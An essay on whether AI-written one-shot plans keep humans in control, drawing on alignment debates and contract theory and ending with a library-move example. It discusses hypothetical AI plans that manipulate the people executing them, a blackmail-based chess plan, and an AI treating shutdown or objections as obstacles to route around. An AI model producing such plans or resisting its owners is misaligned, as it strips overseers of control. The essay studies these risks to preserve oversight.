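If a written plan works as well as a planner who sees what happens, people can get the outcome they asked for without keeping an AI running. They may still have little control over events. They choose the aim when they make the request, but the AI chooses the method, and the plan may leave them few chances to change the aim or the method once work has begun.

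### The search for a plan that works

In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon retells a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most would fail. Most of those that might succeed, he argues, involve something that pursues goals and acquires resources, because resources help with almost any project. Most of these plans also damage things people care about, because human values take much more information to specify than the pursuit of resources does.

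This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the list or who will act on it. Wentworth thinks the danger comes from the difficulty of finding a plan that works, and that people mistakenly look for it in an AI that makes decisions.

Raemon doubts that people inspecting the plans could always recognize and reject the harmful ones, and expects that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth adds that people tend to imagine an oracle producing 100 plans of which perhaps half are reasonable.

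The proportion of harmful plans among those submitted for review greatly affects the proportion among those approved, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose reviewers approve every acceptable plan and catch 90% of the harmful ones, and an oracle gives them 1,000 plans that would work. If half are harmful, they approve 500 acceptable plans and 50 harmful ones, so about 9% of the approved plans are harmful. If 990 are harmful, they approve 10 acceptable plans and 99 harmful ones, so about 91% are harmful.

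One commenter on the dialogue thought that rarity wasn't a serious obstacle. It takes about 7 yes-or-no answers to single out one plan in 100, and only about 33 to single out one in ten billion. Developers could train a model to imitate people's judgements and use it to guide the search. Another commenter replied that finding a plan people approved of would take more than 100,000 years if they had to spend ten hours on each of 100 million plans. The first commenter answered that people can compare two bad attempts long before they see a good one. For example, researchers had trained an AI to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

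Comparisons work for backflips because anyone can see which attempt is closer, but plans are harder to compare. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people choosing between two short plans preferred the more helpful one barely more often than if they had guessed. Training an AI on such preferences may also teach it to write plans that people like instead of good ones, a worry Ngo described in his conversation with Yudkowsky. The harmful plans that reach the reviewers would then be the ones they are least likely to catch, and the 90% in the example would be too high.

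### What human execution changes

Ngo suggested early in that conversation that an AI might be safer if it solved intellectual problems without trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." A plan that people carry out affects the world just as a command sent to a machine does.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed a planner that takes a goal and a description of a situation, which it treats only as hypothetical, and works out how to achieve the goal in that situation. Ngo thought that such a system could reason about how to achieve goals without having any of its own. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. If someone gives it a description of the real world, it will produce a plan for the real world, and nothing inside the planner has to change.

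Ngo also asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He thought allowing only short, high-level plans might help. Yudkowsky considered even 1% lethal in a system capable of designing nanomachines. His example of a perfectly safe high-level plan was a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world, which is safe because the computer has done none of the difficult thinking.

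The same trade-off applies to the short statements of purpose that armies use. If an AI writes only an aim and a few limits, people do most of the thinking and understand most of what they are doing. But when it writes a plan that nobody else could have devised, the result depends on how it chose that plan.

A harmful plan can still be less dangerous when people carry it out, because they can refuse a step or stop work. How much this helps depends on whether they can see the harm in time. A nurse with vaccination instructions knows what each step does and would refuse to use spoiled doses. A technician making a compound that only the AI understands can't offer the same protection, because they may have no warning that it is harmful.

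### Which tasks the argument applies to

Ngo was the commenter who pointed out that Wentworth's argument fails for chess. He listed nine tasks that someone could substitute for curing cancer without changing the argument's structure:

| Task | Does the argument work, in Ngo's view? |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics | Probably not |
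| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

Ngo wanted to know how strongly the first AI able to do each task would pursue goals of its own. Some commenters replied that a powerful, goal-directed AI might cheat even at chess, for example by interfering with its opponent. Ngo thought this was little evidence either way, because such an AI would probably behave badly on any task. He hoped that the first AI able to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. People evolved to pursue goals in a competitive environment, so an AI might surpass them at many intellectual tasks while being less goal-directed. He expected this reasoning to stop helping once systems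 could easily take over, even if they were better at other things.

Other commenters tried to explain where the danger begins. One thought an AI might safely found a company if it only had to trade shares well. If it had to sell a real product against many competitors, the commenter argued, it would need to outwit people, and outwitting its creators would then be a small step. Another pointed out that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe every legal move and exclude everything else.

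People can use the same safeguard for some written plans. If every step must come from a short list of permitted actions, such as ordering particular supplies or changing staff rotas, reviewers can confirm that the plan stays within the list even if they can't predict all its effects. That would suit a hospital's staffing plan. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a list for a plan to cure cancer, because nobody knows which actions a cure will require.

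### A single answer and a continuing loop

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents. The system would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, and it would have no goals to pursue in the world. Bengio and his co-authors accept that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continuing to feed it the observations that follow from each action.

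With a one-shot plan, people ask an oracle what to do but don't keep giving it new observations. Commenters on the proposal discussed how much safer this is. One argued that an agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. An oracle that selects its answers only for truth, in this commenter's view, doesn't adjust them to how people will respond, so a different response leads to a different outcome. The commenter therefore considered an oracle that writes a plan much less worrying than one that runs in a loop. Another thought this was plausible but not certain. A third pointed out that people may use answers very directly, for example by asking what code to put in a robot and then putting it in.

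The argument from truth is weaker when the question specifies an outcome to achieve. The answer to "How long does this concrete take to set?" doesn't depend on whether anyone resists. "Which plan is most likely to get the bridge built, whatever anyone does?" also has a true answer, but the best plan may include responses to people who object to the bridge. An oracle could truthfully recommend that plan even if it had no interest in bridges, so how people word the request affects how much control they keep.

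Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that a feedback loop can also be fairly safe if people judge each step. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests a plan, then further steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward for each suggestion, so the long-term goal stays with the person. It also isn't powerful enough to seize control of the rewards. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to invent them, the AI's best strategy may be to suggest steps that lead to the money.

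Soares expects that under this arrangement people will receive one action at a time without knowing what it is for, while Carlsmith's case depends on people being able to judge the action. If the AI can persuade people to reward bad suggestions, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for an AI takeover. He accepts that some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to judge, and that developers may be unable to build an AI that cares only about short-term reward. Someone could also turn such an AI into a dangerous one fairly easily, or find that an AI trained directly on long-term goals gets better results.

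Carlsmith and the commenter who worried about loops may disagree less than they seem to. In another comment on the proposal, someone suggested that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes rather than outputs, measures those outcomes over a long period, and connects the system tightly to events. Carlsmith's AI gets frequent updates on events, but its reward never depends on what happens a year later. So the number of planning calls is, by itself, a poor measure of danger. An AI trained for years to make companies profitable could write a one-shot plan that is more dangerous than a hundred short suggestions from Carlsmith's AI.

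### Returning to the target after each obstacle

Soares argues that long tasks in a surprising world require an ability to return to the target after each obstacle. A system with this ability behaves as if it wants the outcome, because it changes its route when something gets in the way but keeps pursuing the same target. Soares is describing only behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. He worries that the target may not be the one people asked for, and that the system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

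In his notes on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares applied the same idea to written plans. He imagined a plan for founding a technology company that succeeds almost every time because it contains general methods for finding competitors and putting pressure on their weak points. Such a plan would be frightening no matter what produced it. If it makes whoever carries it out wealthy in a wide range of circumstances, it must contain ways of correcting its course, and the same methods could serve a very different aim.

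So if people replace a live planner with written rules, the rules now contain the corrections that bring things back to the target. A simple case is the clinic's rule to restock vaccines to 40 boxes, however many it has used. Nobody would worry about this rule, because it corrects only one quantity and anyone can change the number or cross it out. A plan becomes harder to control as it corrects for more kinds of disturbance, especially if those include people's attempts to change it.

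Soares compares a plan that can hit a distant target to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself when it meets a mirror. People who change the plan's direction are like someone putting up a mirror, and he thinks it is unnatural to ask the laser to correct for every mirror except theirs. But people can write that exception into a plan in one sentence, such as "if the owners tell you to stop, stop". Soares's worry applies more directly to an AI whose aims developers can't read or edit. It still applies to the AI that writes the plan, because an AI with the wrong target could omit that sentence or give it little effect.

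Other researchers have objected that a system can be good at achieving an aim without being attached to it. A language model that suggests ways around obstacles to one goal will do the same for the opposite goal if the user changes the request. On this view, people keep control as long as they can change the request. With a one-shot plan, the request is fixed once the planner has answered, so changing the aim requires a new plan or people who can adapt the old one.

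If those carrying out the plan also do the replanning, they are the ones who can steer back to the target. Soares counts a team of people and AIs that keeps replanning as a "plan" too, because it can steer events towards a narrow target. But people's targets often change along the way. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* noted that someone who spends five minutes tidying a kitchen pursues that goal single-mindedly, while someone who spends months looking for a job may want a different kind of job by the end. The commenter thought this might help explain why people do less damage than theories about powerful goal-seekers would predict, since people revise their aims when others react badly and a planner with a fixed aim wouldn't.

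Human executors may drop a harmful goal when they see its consequences, but they may also gradually replace a good one with something more convenient. Fixed rules are easier to predict. Jaan Tallinn, another participant in the 2021 discussions, suggested that people like those they work with to follow rules, even at some loss of competence, because this makes them easier to trust. Yudkowsky similarly said that books of regulations exist because people who don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly work out for themselves what the official should do.

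### Plans that make other people predictable

A plan can also need fewer branches because it narrows the range of things other people are likely to do. In the comments on the dialogue, Martin Randall gives the example of someone who asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. The full tree of moves is too large to write down, so an innocent answer would be to play an opening move, look at the reply and ask again. But the user might fall ill or make a careless mistake, so an oracle looking for the most reliable plan might instead recommend asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would then realize that the user knows about his affair and try to lose gracefully.

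If the grandmaster has two reasonable replies at each of 30 moves, a complete plan has more than a billion final branches. The question about Madrid makes almost all of them unnecessary, because fewer things can happen once he wants to lose. The written plan is shorter but covers a larger share of what can happen.

Many ordinary plans also make people more predictable, but in harmless ways. A restaurant takes bookings to know how many customers to expect, and a builder pays a deposit so that a supplier will set materials aside. Customers and suppliers understand these arrangements and can decline them, but the grandmaster has no such choice. Anyone reviewing a surprisingly short plan for a difficult task should therefore ask what makes it so short and whether the people it depends on have agreed to their part.

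Randall's example doesn't show that a capable planner must produce plans like this. Ngo accepted that a highly goal-directed system would do the task better, but replied that a system doesn't have to be highly goal-directed to do it very well. The oracle has a reason to choose the question about Madrid if it is asked for the highest possible chance of winning by any means, but not if it is asked for an excellent chance and may answer only with chess moves.

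### Who decides where the plan is silent

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who decides the rest. In a theory that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in 1986, and that Hart and John Moore extended in 1990, whoever owns an asset has the right to make the decisions about it that the contract doesn't cover. They call this a residual right of control.

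Suppose a school pays a company to drive children to lessons every weekday morning, and the contract doesn't mention weekends. If the company owns the bus, the school has to negotiate to use it for a Saturday trip. If the school owns the bus and pays the company only for driving and maintenance, the school decides how to use it on Saturdays. The contract's wording about weekday mornings could be the same in both cases.

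A one-shot plan divides control in a similar way. The planner influences every decision that the plan specifies. Decisions the plan leaves out stay with whoever has the money, the buildings and the authority over staff, unless a catch-all branch reassigns them. Reviewers can therefore learn a lot about control from the wording of that branch. "Use your judgement" gives the unlisted decisions to the executors, "ask the owners" gives them to the owners, and "ask the planner" gives them back to the AI.

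Every branch that helps a plan handle a surprise also settles in advance a decision that someone on the spot might have made differently. Deciding in advance may be worthwhile if only the planner has the necessary knowledge, or if there won't be time to think later. It is less worthwhile if the decision depends on what people want, because their wishes may have changed since the AI wrote the plan.

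A plan's owners can usually discard it. A bus company can sue a school that breaks their contract, but an AI that wrote a plan has no comparable claim on the people who asked for it. The owners' legal power may still give them little practical control. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone who knows much more than the boss may have real authority because the boss approves whatever they recommend. If a board has to approve 100 decisions in an AI-written plan but can judge only 20, it has formal authority over all 100, but the AI has in effect made the other 80.

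The theory also predicts that people put more effort into things they will control. Owners who know that unlisted cases will come to them have a reason to learn how the plan works. If the plan leaves them nothing to decide, they may know very little about it when something goes badly wrong, and repairing a plan requires knowing why its steps are there.

### One plan in two versions

A harmless project shows how much the wording matters. A town library is moving to a new building, and its board asks an AI for a plan. Staff will carry it out over a year and should open the new library on 1 September. Both versions of the plan contain the same schedule, the same budget and the same branches for foreseeable problems such as late shelves. They differ only in what staff do about everything else:

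- **Version A:** "If something happens that this plan doesn't cover, pause the work it affects and ask the board. If the board objects to any part of the plan, pause that part until the board has decided."
- **Version B:** "If something happens that this plan doesn't cover, do whatever best protects the September opening. If the board objects to any part of the plan, give it the explanation in the appendix and continue with the work."

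In March, the board learns that many older readers can't easily get to the new site. Several members want to keep a reading room in the old building, whose lease ends in May.

| Point in the project | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The board can change anything in the plan | The board can change anything, including the rule about objections |
| The new floor turns out to need strengthening | Staff ask the board what to do | Staff choose the repair that best protects the opening date |
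| The board objects to closing the old building | Staff pause the closure while the board decides | Staff give the prepared explanation and continue until the board orders them to stop |
| The lease is about to end | The board has already decided whether to extend it | The lease ends unless the board has stepped in |
| After the lease has ended | The board can change services in the new building but may not get the old one back | The same |

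The board has the same legal powers throughout and can cancel either version at any time. An objection is enough to keep the choice open in Version A, but in Version B the board has to notice that its objection has changed nothing and then act before May. Staff in Version B respond to the objection much as they would to a late delivery, by finding the response that keeps the project on course. Their prepared explanation may be accurate and persuasive, but an objection that the September opening is the wrong aim still cannot change the aim.

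Rules for objections can also help the board. A third wording might be "if the board objects, show it what each alternative would cost, and wait for its decision". This prepares for disagreement as carefully as Version B does but leaves the decision to the board.

Version A is slow. If 30 unlisted problems come up, the board takes a week to answer each, and half of them hold up the whole project, the library opens 15 weeks late. Now suppose the board lets staff settle any problem whose fix costs less than £5,000 and can be undone later. If that covers 24 of the 30, only six go to the board, and if half of those hold up the project, the delay is three weeks. The board gives up many small decisions but still makes those that are more expensive or can't be undone.

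Neither wording helps once a choice is final. A board that wants to keep its options open should ask, before work starts, when each major step becomes hard to reverse, and schedule its own review before each of those dates. In this project, a review in April would be more useful than one in June.

It also matters who or what carries out the plan. A librarian working from Version B might see that the board should decide about the lease, and phone its chair even though the plan doesn't include that step. Software following the same text would contact the chair only if someone had written that instruction.
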